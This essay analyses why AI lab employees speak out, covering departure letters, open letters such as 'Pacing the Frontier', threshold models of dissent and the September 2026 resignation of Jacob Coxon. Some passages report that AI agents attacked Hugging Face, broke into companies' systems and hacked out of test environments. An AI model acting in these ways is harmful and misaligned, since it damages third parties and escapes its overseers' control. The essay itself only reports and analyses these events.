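The letter's timing can be read in several ways. Zarkesh says only that "recent events" compelled him to speak. The letter is dated 26 November, a week after Anthropic's shares began trading, and was updated on 1 December. It mentions the delay to Anthropic's next large training run. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei announced that delay on 30 November, so Zarkesh probably revised at least that passage after Amodei's essay. The Week's *Anthropic* reports that the offering made nearly all of the company's 5,300 employees millionaires. If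 Zarkesh kept his shares, criticising the company could have cost him money. If he was waiting for the listing to go through, he had less to lose financially by writing the letter afterwards.

### Why few colleagues spoke up before September 2026

Within hours of Coxon's resignation, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote publicly that Coxon was correct (Axios, *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, 2026). The letters of Leike, Sharma and Hitzig drew no comparable response from colleagues. Altman did concede that Leike was right about how much OpenAI still had to do, but a chief executive risks little by agreeing that more work remains.

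Vagueness can explain the response to Sharma, whose letter contained no proposal that a colleague could endorse, but not the response to Leike or Hitzig, who made plain accusations. Their specificity may have made them harder to support. To support Hitzig by name, an OpenAI employee would have had to say that the company's new source of income might manipulate its users, while OpenAI was in a public row with Anthropic over a Super Bowl advertisement on the same subject. Coxon's claim that the people building AI fear it could kill everyone was easier to endorse, because safety researchers had been saying so for years. But Hubinger went further by also saying that Anthropic had no plan yet, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026).

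The writers' reputations fit Lohmann's model fairly well. Leike and Sharma ran safety teams, and Hitzig had joined OpenAI to help it anticipate problems, so colleagues would have expected all three to be worried. Coxon's letter would have been more surprising, because Coxon had spent three years on pretraining, the stage at which a model acquires its basic capabilities. Zarkesh's background made his letter just as surprising, but it has not set off a similar response. He was also asking Anthropic's staff to trust OpenAI more, and many of them may disagree.

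Which company a researcher left explains less about how colleagues responded. Colleagues were similarly silent when Sharma and Hitzig left different labs in the same week, but responded very differently to Sharma and Coxon, who left the same lab seven months apart. OpenAI's exit agreement may have discouraged some former staff from replying to Leike in 2024, but it did not bind his colleagues still at the company.

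That leaves timing, the explanation that fits best but is hardest to test. Between February and September 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and lab employees signed a letter asking for a slower pace. Someone willing to speak once 10% of her colleagues had done so might have seen almost nobody speaking in February and many by September. But the attack also gave people a new reason to worry. Perhaps the staff who stayed silent about Sharma's letter in February weren't afraid and just didn't agree with him yet. It would help to ask Coxon's public supporters what they thought of Sharma's letter when it came out, especially if they have messages from the time.

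### The letters nobody writes

Most people who leave a lab publish nothing about it. Fortune (2025) covered a report that put retention among employees hired over the previous two years at 80% for Anthropic, 78% for DeepMind and 67% for OpenAI. These figures are for staff generally and are more than a year old, but they imply that between a fifth and a third of recent hires had left, yet only a handful of departure letters exist.

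Many of those people went to competitors. Engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than the reverse, and for DeepMind the ratio was almost 11 to 1. People may make such a move because they disapprove of their old employer or because they got a better offer. Around the time Sharma resigned, the safety researcher Dylan Scandinaro left Anthropic for OpenAI, while Harsh Mehta and Behnam Neyshabur said they were leaving to "start something new", according to VKTR. We can't tell from these moves what any of them thought of Anthropic's strategy. Departure letters also leave out the views of people who are happy at a lab and stay.

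The number of letters can't measure how common disagreement is. Suppose 200 people leave a lab in a year and four of them publish letters criticizing it. If one critic in 20 writes a letter, 80 of the people who left were critics, but if half of critics write one, only eight were. If eight letters appear the following year, disagreement may have doubled, or the same number of critics may have become twice as likely to write.

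Press coverage makes the problem worse. When Benton left, *Another Anthropic researcher warns of AI race risks after quitting* (Rai, 2026) added him to a growing list of prominent researchers who had left after raising concerns. The list is accurate, but nobody keeps a matching list of people who left contented. The letters have also become so familiar that a commentator quoted by PC Gamer called the AI safety resignation letter "a distinct literary genre". Readers who expect a letter from every departing safety researcher will learn less from the next one.

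Comparing a departure letter with what its writer and others said while at the lab can still show what people felt able to say only after leaving. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone above 10% while working at Anthropic, so employees could evidently give such an estimate there. It is harder to find current employees saying under their own names that Anthropic's net impact is hard to justify, as Zarkesh did after leaving. Some may believe it but keep quiet, while others, like Zarkesh, may not reach that conclusion until they have spent a few months elsewhere.

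Sharma's footnote is better evidence of a restriction because it names two finished documents that he wrote as an employee and wanted to publish. He could discuss them inside the company, but he still could not show them to outsiders after he left.

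## Open letters and knowing what colleagues think

A departure letter reveals one person's view, while an open letter signed by hundreds of current staff can also change what each of them believes the others think. This matters if people are staying quiet because they misjudge what their colleagues think.

### Why agreement is not enough

In *Rational Ritual* (2001), the political scientist Michael Chwe explains why people who agree may still fail to act together. In his example, two colleagues are at opposite ends of a crowded bus when a friend on the pavement shouts to them both to get off for a drink. Each wants to go only if the other does. Both hear the shout, but unless they make eye contact, neither can be sure the other heard, so both may stay on the bus.

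Chwe also describes four people who are each willing to join a protest, but only if they are certain that at least three of the four will take part. Ann knows that Ben and Dee are willing, so she knows of three willing people, including herself. But Ben's only other acquaintance is Cal, whom Ann doesn't know. If Cal were unwilling, Ben would know of only two willing people and would stay at home. Ann can't rule that out, and she has the same doubt about Dee, so she stays at home. The other three are in the same position, so nobody protests.

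The four people have four acquaintanceships among them. If three of those instead linked Ann, Ben and Cal to one another, each would know that all three were willing to protest and that the other two knew this, so all three would protest. They need common knowledge of their willingness, which a close group can have when a larger, looser one does not.

Private conversations at a lab can leave researchers in Ann's position. A group chat creates common knowledge only among its members. When Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026, an Anthropic employee wrote that he "took the group chat public", according to The Irish Times. A published list of signatures can create common knowledge among hundreds of people at once, because everyone who reads it knows that the others can read it too.

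### How the rules for signing change the risk

If a list of signatures grows in public, the first person to sign faces *k*, the full penalty for a lone critic. Organisers can avoid this by keeping the names secret until they have a minimum number. If they fall short, they publish nothing and nobody is penalised. If they reach the minimum, they publish all the names together, so every signer appears on a list of at least that length.

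In the earlier team of ten, eight people objected to the training run but only two said so. Suppose an organiser offers all ten a letter with a minimum number of signatures, and each person signs only if that minimum guarantees enough fellow signers to meet their threshold.

| Minimum number of signatures | Signatures collected in secret | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | The organiser publishes nothing |
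| 4 | 4 | The letter appears, and the other four critics then join |
| 8 | 8 | The letter appears with all eight critics |
| 9 | 8 | The organiser publishes nothing |

Any minimum from four to eight signers works, although nobody's opinion or penalty has changed. Signers don't have to guess what their colleagues think, but they do have to trust the organiser, because a leaked list of two names would expose the people the rule was meant to protect. A letter that covers several companies would also need a minimum for each one, since a hundred signers at Google give little protection to a lone signer at Meta.

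Anonymous signing reduces the risk differently. The researcher who values honesty at 4 and faces a *k* of 10 speaks once 60% of her colleagues have. Suppose an anonymous signature carries a risk of only 1, because the organisers might leak it, but gives her only half the satisfaction, or 2. Her net gain is 1, so she signs anonymously even if nobody else has signed. She waits to give her name until 70% are speaking, because doing so earlier would gain her less than 1. The anonymous option therefore brings in people who would have stayed silent, but it also encourages others to withhold their names.

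None of the four letters below appears to have had an announced minimum.

### November 2023: a cascade towards management

OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman on Friday 17 November 2023. The following Monday, a letter from staff became public, demanding that the board resign and reinstate Altman and Greg Brockman, who had quit in protest. The signers said they might otherwise leave for a new Microsoft subsidiary that the two men were to run, where Microsoft had assured them there were jobs for everyone. More than 500 of about 770 employees had signed when the letter came out, and more than 700 by the next day. Altman returned to OpenAI within the week.

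Senior executives signed the letter, including Mira Murati, whom the board had just made interim chief executive and then replaced. Ilya Sutskever, who had voted as a board member to remove Altman, also signed. The board was formally in charge, but anyone deciding whether to sign could see that most of their managers and colleagues opposed the board.

Refusing can become the expensive choice in such a situation. Let *s* be the cost of being the only person who hasn't signed, and suppose the cost of refusing grows in proportion to *r*, the share who have. A person now signs when

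*e* ≥ *k*(1 − *r*) − *s* × *r*

An employee who thinks the board was right would compromise her integrity somewhat by signing, so her *e* might be −2. If *k* is 3 and *s* is 5, she signs once 62.5% of her colleagues have, slightly less than the share that had signed when the letter became public. She would then be endorsing a demand she opposes, which is preference falsification in Kuran's full sense.

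There is some evidence of such pressure. Business Insider reported in December 2023 that a group of long-serving employees with a lot of equity had drafted the letter and phoned colleagues late on Sunday night, urging them to sign. An unnamed employee said some people had felt pressure to sign. Business Insider also reported little enthusiasm for actually moving to Microsoft, so some signers may have sincerely wanted Altman back without wanting to carry out their threat.

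That is thin evidence for widespread falsification, since it rests on a few anonymous accounts. Most staff had good reasons to sign willingly. Many liked Altman, the board had barely explained its decision, and a planned sale of employees' shares was at risk. The letter does show that an almost unanimous list can form in a few days, and that signing such a list is weaker evidence of a person's private view than signing a shorter one or refusing to sign.

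### June 2024: thirteen signers

*A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* asked the labs to let staff raise concerns about risk without punishment. Six of its 13 signers withheld their names. The Hill quotes the signers' explanation that some of them "reasonably fear various forms of retaliation". They also argued that ordinary whistleblower protections were not enough, because these focus on illegal activity and many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated.

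Little is publicly known about how the 13 signatories found each other. They had some protection, since the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig represented them for free and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter. OpenAI pointed to its anonymous hotline but did not adopt the four demands as a package.

Most of the signers who gave their names had already left the company they were criticising. Only five of the 13 still worked at a lab. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind gave his name, and the other four, all at OpenAI, stayed anonymous. A researcher at OpenAI who read the list therefore learned that at least four colleagues shared her concerns, but not who they were.

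### February 2026: military AI

The Google and OpenAI employees who signed the letter "We Will Not Be Divided" made an explicit argument about common knowledge. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop its ban on using its models for domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and was also negotiating with Google and OpenAI. The signers urged their leaders to refuse, as Anthropic had. They wrote that the government was trying to divide the companies by making each fear that another would give in. "That strategy only works if none of us know where the others stand," they wrote, as quoted in TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits*.

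The organisers came from outside both companies and said they had no ties to any AI company, political party or advocacy group, according to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in solidarity with Anthropic*. They verified that every signer was a current employee. Outside organisers don't risk their jobs, so they can go first when everyone on a team is too cautious to.

The list grew in public, and *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (Awesome Capital, 2026), a repost of a news report, put it at more than 200 names on 26 February. The next day, *Employees at Google and OpenAI support Anthropic’s Pentagon stand in open letter* (Silberling, 2026) counted over 300 from Google and over 60 from OpenAI. TechRadar later counted nearly a thousand. A cascade would look like this, but the Pentagon's deadline for Anthropic also passed and the government labelled the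 company a "supply chain risk", which may have persuaded people to sign regardless of how many others had.

Management partly sided with the signers. Engadget reported that Altman told staff OpenAI would draw the same red lines as Anthropic. But TechRadar said OpenAI and Google were both reportedly negotiating to take up the arrangement Anthropic had rejected. Google's staff also had a precedent from 2018, when thousands of them protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme to analyse drone footage, and the company let the contract expire.

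Knowing where others stand helps if each company would refuse a contract as long as its competitors did, but not if a company would rather take the contract the others turned down. Chwe's two colleagues can use common knowledge to get off the bus together because both want the drink, but it can't stop either from taking a better offer.

### July 2026: *Pacing the Frontier*

More than 1,100 employees signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) that summer, a week after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. The letter asked the US government to back international work on the methods and institutions needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. It did not ask any company to slow down yet. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, everyone may be safer if all the labs slow down, but any lab that slows alone risks defeat. Common knowledge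 among staff can't solve that problem, which may be why the signers asked for tools that could verify and enforce a slowdown.

In *Pacing the Frontier*, akrolsmir (2026) posted a copy of the list from launch day, which has 1,134 signers. Anthropic employed 533 of them, OpenAI 330, Google 191 and Meta 62. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, reproduced a slightly later estimate, based on LinkedIn headcounts, that 9.8% of Anthropic's workforce had signed, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. These percentages understate support among researchers, because the headcounts include sales and office staff and senior technical people seem to have signed at a much higher rate. Mowshowitz noticed only one conspicuous absence, xAI.

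Metz and Ghaffary report in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt* that employees circulated the text before it was public. Huxiu's *OpenAI、Anthropic超1100名员工联名，要求AI刹车* (2026), a repost of a Chinese blog article, says that the organisers verified signers' identities. An OpenAI researcher known online as Roon said that he had signed under his real name and that the organisers chose to display his pseudonym, which is consistent with the identity checks Huxiu describes.

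*Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) gives a count of 1,324 signatories to *Pacing the Frontier* by 2 August. About 86% of them had signed by the end of the first day, whereas roughly four fifths of the names on the military letter arrived after it had passed 200. This difference does not show that only the military letter set off a cascade. If people signed *Pacing the Frontier* because they heard that colleagues had, most of that happened in private before the launch, and the public count could not reveal it.

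### What the anonymous signatures show

On the launch-day copy of *Pacing the Frontier*, 267 of the 1,134 signers (about 24%) were anonymous, compared with six of 13 (46%) for Right to Warn. The lower share does not necessarily mean that fear had halved in two years.

The smaller list is too short to give a precise anonymous share. If two of its anonymous signers had given their names, the share would have been 31%. The two letters also asked for different things. Signing *Right to Warn* meant suggesting that one's employer might punish people for telling the truth, while signing *Pacing the Frontier* meant agreeing with one's chief scientist about what the government should do. Someone equally afraid of her employer in both years could reasonably have withheld her name the first time and given it the second. The gap is much wider among signers who still worked at a lab, with four of five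 anonymous on the first letter against about a quarter on the second, but that comparison has the same flaw and includes even fewer people.

Fear can also fall while the anonymous share rises. Suppose ten people sign a risky letter, six of them by name. The following year the risk is lower, so all ten give their names, and ten more who had been too afraid to sign at all now sign anonymously. The anonymous share rises from 40% to 50%, although everyone is less afraid. People may also withhold their names for reasons unrelated to their employer, such as an uncertain visa or a dislike of online abuse.

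The *Pacing the Frontier* list allows a better comparison because anonymous entries still include the employer. If people signed anonymously mainly because they feared management, anonymity should have been more common at Meta, whose chief executive opposed the letter's message, than at Anthropic, whose chief executive signed it. Nobody seems to have published a breakdown of anonymous signatures by employer.

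### Was *Pacing the Frontier* dissent?

Dario Amodei and several other Anthropic founders signed *Pacing the Frontier*, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Anthropic announced that it supported the petition. OpenAI said that the world might at some point need to pace AI development and that it hoped to help build the tools to do so. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) reports that Altman said OpenAI researchers helped shape the letter, but according to the other Axios article, OpenAI itself helped shape its language. The difference matters because researchers who draft a text on their own initiative are in a different position from those sent by their company to negotiate it.

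On this evidence, Anthropic and OpenAI employees who signed were mostly repeating company policy. Metz and Ghaffary note that Anthropic had already said in June that the world would benefit from being able to slow or temporarily halt AI development. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many signers, as saying "they don't want a pause". The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reports former Microsoft executive Steven Sinofsky's complaint that the companies "could just stop". That is unfair to a junior engineer, who can't stop anything, but reasonable to say to a chief executive. If the signers were disagreeing with anyone in power, it was mainly with the White House, which had resisted international rules for AI.

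By contrast, the 62 Meta employees on the launch-day list were publicly contradicting Mark Zuckerberg, who said on the day the letter came out that rival labs' talk about AI was "overwhelmingly filled with doom". Meta's chief scientist had also signed, which must have made it safer for them. When Gold (2026) asked about the letter for *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, Meta declined to comment. Google gave only a general statement about developing AI safely.

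The mild wording explains why so many people signed and why the list reveals so little. Mowshowitz thought the drafters had balanced explicitness against signatures about as well as anyone could. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that AI could cause human extinction, called the result "softpedaling" and objected that a phrase like "address emerging risks" could mean anything from better security to preventing the end of humanity. John Schulman, the former OpenAI co-founder, wrote beside his signature that the statement helped establish common knowledge of a possible need for coordination, and it probably did. But if a researcher thinks her own lab should stop training now, she learned only that a thousand people would support something much weaker, and she still doesn't know how many of them agree with her.

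The letter may nevertheless have made later criticism easier. Once Anthropic and OpenAI had endorsed the idea of slowing down, they would have looked foolish punishing an employee for repeating it, so employees could say that much at almost no risk. Stronger statements also departed less from what the labs had endorsed. Some signers made such statements at once, in comments that the site published as their personal views. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race". His colleague Micah Carroll wrote that an indefinite ban on AI development might soon be urgently needed. They were a minority, since only 70 of the 1,134 signers commented on the first day, and one who posted about the letter elsewhere made clear that he did not favour stopping.

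Coxon signed by name in July, as did Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, Julie Steele of OpenAI and Andreas Kirsch of Google DeepMind, who all spoke publicly after Coxon resigned. The list covered about 4% of the three labs' staff, so if signing were unrelated to speaking up later, we would expect none of these four to be on it. But the overlap doesn't show that signing made speaking easier, because people who were very worried in July were more likely both to sign then and to speak in September. Hundreds of other named signers attracted no attention that autumn.

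A company's endorsement of the letter didn't protect signers in other disputes, either. Jasmine Wang's name is on the launch-day list, and OpenAI fired her nine weeks later. The company gave other reasons, and there is no evidence that her signature played a part, but a colleague who had seen signing as a safe way to start speaking up may have become less sure about going further.

Most Anthropic and OpenAI staff who signed *Pacing the Frontier* were saying something their employer approved of at the time, but for some, signing could still have been a first step toward open dissent. The most informative cases would be people who signed anonymously in July and criticised their employer by name in September, though only the organisers could identify them.

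## The September 2026 resignation and what followed

The events of September 2026 look more like a cascade than any other episode at a frontier lab. On 8 September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Within a day, three Anthropic employees backed part of his message, and by the weekend the chief executives of both companies were calling for slower development.

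### From Pachocki's essay to Amodei's

On Sunday 6 September, two days before Coxon spoke, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published an essay called "An Alien Mind". Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes his view that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. He hoped labs would routinely slow down voluntarily until they had shared safety standards, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI top scientist urges ‘extreme caution’ with pace of AI*. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* reported that Altman reposted the essay and called it important.

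Pachocki also writes, in a passage that Willison (2026) quotes, that the best argument for quickly training much smarter models is the need for defences against other AI systems, though he warns against using this argument to excuse recklessness.

X encodes the time of each post in its identifying number, which gives the order of the next five statements to the minute.

| When (San Francisco time) | Who | What they said |
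|---|---|---|
| Sunday 6 September | Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist | Labs can't responsibly keep scaling at full speed for much longer |
| Tuesday 8 September, 10:28 a.m. | Aidan Clark, OpenAI's vice-president of research | He is asking himself whether things are moving too fast |
| Tuesday, 5:04 p.m. | Jacob Coxon | He has resigned, and neither company is acting responsibly |
| Tuesday, 6:27 p.m. | Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic | Coxon is correct that staff believe AI could kill everyone |
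| Tuesday, 11:18 p.m. | Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic | AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction |
| Wednesday 9 September, 2:24 p.m. | Drake Thomas, who works on safety at Anthropic | The fear is real and is not marketing |
| Saturday 12 September | Dario Amodei, then Sam Altman | The industry should slow down |

Two researchers who had recently left Anthropic and Google DeepMind added their own warnings that Thursday, according to Mint's *Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon quits over AI safety*. Altman held a company-wide meeting that week, and two attendees told Isaac and Conger that he was willing to slow down alongside competing labs (*Doomsday conversations snowball at AI firms as workers urge caution*).

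Amodei's essay asked labs to let outside evaluators work inside them, report incidents and track safety practices. He promised that Anthropic would do this without waiting for anyone else. WYSO's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026) reports that Altman soon agreed, said OpenAI would do the same, and told Fortune he had delayed the company's stock market listing until 2027 because of safety concerns.

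### What Coxon claimed and gave up

*A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026) reproduces the posts in which Coxon, then 27, explained his resignation. Coxon wrote that the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He also described something close to preference falsification, writing that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" but express fear in private.

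Some executives had not toned their views down much, though. *Silicon Valley voices growing concern over existential risks of AI* (Ghaffary, 2026) reports that Amodei had put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25%, and that Elon Musk had said the chance of AI destroying humanity could be as high as 20%.

Coxon thought the two companies were racing for different reasons. He wrote that many people at OpenAI had not absorbed what was at stake, while staff at Anthropic had, but believed nobody else would act responsibly and so felt they had to get there first. He thought the Hugging Face attack had made it easier for American labs to agree on a slower pace, but that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on making models more capable. He ended by asking lab researchers whether they would keep working without objecting or call for different conditions.

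He did not accuse either company of a specific breach. He told Axios that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he expected that the pressure to race would make companies cut corners. Stanciuc made a similar distinction, noting that he had called the labs' safety work inadequate to the pressure on it, rather than fake. A week after resigning he went further and wrote that Anthropic had "largely initiated" the race to build self-improving AI. By then he had also explained that he mainly disagreed with its leaders over whether the United States and China could ever negotiate an alternative, according to Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026).

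Coxon gave up all his equity in Anthropic by leaving before any of it had vested. He would have lost the same shares if he had resigned silently, so the loss does not show how much he would have given up for the right to speak. Some of the shares would have vested if he had waited two more months, which shows that he was in a hurry.

He kept his equity in OpenAI, so he might profit if Anthropic suffers. But he criticised OpenAI just as harshly and wanted both companies to slow down, which would probably make his remaining shares worth less.

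### Who agreed by name

The table below lists current staff and chief executives who spoke publicly that month about AI's dangers or its pace. It includes people who spoke before Coxon and people who only backed Amodei's essay.

| Lab | Executives | Heads of teams | Other staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Altman, Pachocki, Clark | Dean Ball | Daniel Selsam, Julie Steele |
| Anthropic | Amodei | Hubinger, Marks | Thomas |
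| Google DeepMind | Demis Hassabis | | Andreas Kirsch |
| xAI | Musk | | |
| Meta | | | |

Nine of these 13 people run a team, a company or a large part of one. Journalists prefer to quote senior people, so the list probably leaves out many junior ones. Even so, it is much shorter than the list of signatories to the July letter on pacing.

Other counts vary widely. The Associated Press, in a report that Fortune (2026) carried, found two current Anthropic employees who had replied in agreement. A week later, CNN counted dozens of Coxon's colleagues across the industry, without separating current staff from former staff. The two are easy to confuse. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, called Joe Benton an Anthropic safety researcher, but Benton had left in late August.

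### How well the sequence fits the model

A threshold model predicts that the people with the least to lose will speak first. Pachocki and Clark fit this pattern, because a company can't easily replace its chief scientist or a vice-president of research. The Anthropic staff who followed Coxon fit it too, since two team leaders spoke before Thomas. But they spoke only hours apart, and Marks may have replied five hours after Hubinger because he had been at dinner.

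Coxon fits less well. A former colleague described him as a "normal researcher" in Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*, and a friend had once tried and failed to talk him out of working on pretraining. He was therefore the kind of unexpected critic whose dissent is most informative in Lohmann's model, but not an obvious candidate for the lowest threshold. Resigning also removed the penalty he would have faced for dissenting as an employee, so he didn't need to wait for others to speak first.

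Thomas's case also fits the model poorly. He wrote that he would immediately give up all his equity for a 1% better chance of surviving AI. If he meant that literally, the threat of losing it can't have kept him from speaking earlier.

Under the model, each statement should also make the next one less risky. At OpenAI, Altman's repost showed staff that he would not take offence at a call for caution. Clark posted two days later and was more tentative than Pachocki, saying he wasn't sure whether things were moving too fast. We would expect that order if Pachocki had made it safer to speak, but there is no evidence that Clark was waiting for permission.

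Anthropic's response to Hubinger was clearer. Financial Express' *‘I resigned from Anthropic’* (2026) reports that he put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%. In a follow-up, it says, he cited Anthropic's Risk Report and said the risk from present models was low. When CNN asked the company for comment, it pointed to that follow-up, according to Scripps News. A colleague who read this would have learned that she could give a similar estimate without getting into trouble, though she might have known that already from Amodei's estimate of 25%. OpenAI staff had less reason to feel safe after the October firings.

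The response surprised almost everyone, including Coxon. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, thought the discussion had spread further than even the most experienced commentators would have predicted. Lichtenberg noted that Coxon's post drew more than 100 million views within days, compared with 6.1 million for Jan Leike's resignation post and about a million for Mrinank Sharma's.

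The surprise in September was how many people outside the labs were paying attention, whereas Kuran wrote about surprise at how many people join a revolt. After the July letter, no one in the field can have been very surprised that safety researchers at Anthropic were worried.

The most useful check on preference falsification is whether the speakers had long held their views, and their accounts differ. The Anthropic employee who wrote "It's what we've all been saying" was describing an old opinion. But Clark wrote that "for the first time" he was asking himself "if things are moving too fast." Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit that week, wrote that he "now" saw a meaningful risk of catastrophe in the very near term. Unlike Kuran's revolutionaries, Clark and Christiano were not exaggerating how early they became worried, since they presented their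 alarm as new.

Coxon had worried about superintelligence for years, but he told Hindustan Times he had assumed that governments would coordinate a slowdown if one became necessary. He seems to have lost confidence in that assumption rather than hidden his opposition all along.

### What his colleagues already knew

Coxon rejects the label of whistleblower. As he sees it, he revealed no secrets and only said in public what researchers say to each other in private. If he is right, pluralistic ignorance does not easily explain the episode, because his colleagues already knew what the others thought and his resignation could not have corrected mistaken beliefs about one another.

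There is good evidence that many of them did know. One Anthropic employee told the group chat that the only change was that the message was "public-facing now". A researcher who had recently left another lab told CNN that people often talked about the danger at Silicon Valley parties, and that anyone who spent a few hours in the community would notice how many people were worried.

Coxon's resignation mainly changed who was listening to warnings about AI risk. Lichtenberg reports that within about two days, Senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell" and a British MP had proposed banning out-of-control model development. A researcher who had felt that speaking up was pointless might now think it worthwhile.

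The threshold formula can represent this without any change in what colleagues know. The earlier version with *b*, the value of adding one's voice when nobody else is speaking, gives a threshold of 1 − *e*/(*k* − *b*). Suppose *e* is 4, *k* is 10, and *b* is 0 because nobody outside the lab is listening. A researcher then waits until 60% of her colleagues have spoken. If public attention raises *b* to 6, her threshold falls to zero and she speaks at once, even though she has learned nothing new about her colleagues' views and her employer could punish her as severely as before.

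Staff probably still didn't fully know each other's views, since not everyone was in the group chat and insiders gave journalists vague estimates. The researcher who spoke to CNN said a majority would see "some chance" of AI killing everyone, which could mean 1% or 50%. Lambert thought a substantial group of lab employees shared Coxon's views, but he wasn't sure they were a majority. Isaac and Conger reported that staff at OpenAI, Meta and Google also discussed Coxon's posts among themselves, so they may have learned more about Anthropic's staff than Anthropic's staff learned about each other.

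### A week of alarming news

People may also have spoken out at the same time because they had all read the same news. OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed over the summer that their models had broken into real companies' systems. WYSO reported that outside researchers then found further incidents, which they say OpenAI had known about and kept quiet.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3. On September 6 it said it had built an "automated research intern" and published an account of how AI was speeding up its own work. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) covers that account. On September 8 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had produced a proof for one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. According to Nolan, it also told reporters that day that it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than Astra.

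In the threshold formula, such news raises *e* for everyone at once, so many people can start speaking in the same week without influencing each other. Clark's post is the best evidence for this, since he wrote it more than six hours before Coxon's and said his doubt was new. Marks also mentioned the models that had hacked their way out of test environments.

But the Hugging Face attack had been public since July, and neither Hubinger nor Marks needed seven weeks to understand it. Both wrote in response to Coxon, Hubinger after 83 minutes. The news and the resignation could easily both have prompted people to speak. No one can say how many of them would have spoken that month if Coxon had left quietly.

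### Help from allies and the press

Coxon told Hindustan Times that he decided to leave on his own, then asked friends and people in the AI safety community for advice. Researchers at nonprofits that had long warned of catastrophe quickly amplified his posts. Some of these nonprofits have funders with ties to effective altruism. People who want faster AI development saw this as a coordinated plot to bring in global regulation that would favour the largest companies.

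Lambert took a more moderate view, calling the episode "an opportunistic media coordination" rather than a mass political campaign. Coxon had arranged an exclusive story with the *Wall Street Journal* before he posted. Lambert suspected that Coxon had also told advocacy groups of his plans and asked them to spread the word, which Lambert considered normal practice. Daniel Kokotajlo appeared on Joe Rogan's podcast the same day, which made the episode look like a well-executed campaign. Lambert still thought that Coxon was sincere and that nobody involved knew how far the story would go.

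Advance planning would explain much of the speed. Lambert mentions support from established researchers who knew Coxon intended to resign. There is no evidence that Hubinger was among them, but if he was, his quick reply may have been less spontaneous than it looked. Such planning would not make anyone's support insincere. Arranging colleagues' support in advance is the same method as collecting signatures privately and publishing them together.

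The allied groups had promoted earlier warnings with much less success, so their support can't explain the size of the audience. Lichtenberg points to a change in public opinion. Polls in February and March 2026 showed Americans turning against new data centres, and by September 64% of respondents in one survey opposed building them rapidly. People who already disliked the industry were more willing to listen to someone leaving it.

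He also suggests an "availability cascade", a term that Kuran coined with the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. People find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it, and they repeat it to others. This can spread a true claim as easily as a false one, so 100 million views are no evidence that Coxon was right. An availability cascade differs from preference falsification because it changes people's private views. It probably explains more about the public than about lab researchers, who had heard the claim many times before.

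Lambert and his friends outside OpenAI and Anthropic think people at the labs, especially Anthropic, work with a "religious energy" that distorts their view of events. Most accounts of the episode ignore this possibility. Marks wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". If that is true, a junior researcher who thinks extinction is very unlikely may have more reason to hide her view than one who fears it. Nobody has reported such a case, but a wave of public alarm would not prompt such a researcher to speak up.

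### What the chief executives stood to gain

The chief executives had their own reasons to agree. OpenAI and Anthropic were making the most capable models at the time, and a joint slowdown would preserve their lead. Agreement could also help them keep worried staff. Marks wrote that many people at AI companies "desperately want to slow down", and Isaac and Conger found that employees were urging executives to pause.

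Their statements also committed them to little. A binding slowdown looked unlikely, since Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said on the day Coxon resigned that the United States couldn't pause because China wouldn't. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, complained that technology companies often say one thing while paying lobbyists to do the opposite, and cited OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat mandatory outside audits in several states. OpenAI responded, according to Axios, that it was working on safeguards that governments did not yet require, such as a policy for publicly reporting serious incidents. Even Altman's decision to delay the stock market listing was a smaller concession than it seemed, since Nolan had reported three days earlier that the timeline was already slipping towards 2027.

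Self-interest doesn't explain everything they did. Anthropic's chief executive had just told investors that the industry needed to slow down, even though the company hoped to list its shares within weeks, at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion. Letting outsiders work inside the company also risks embarrassing it.

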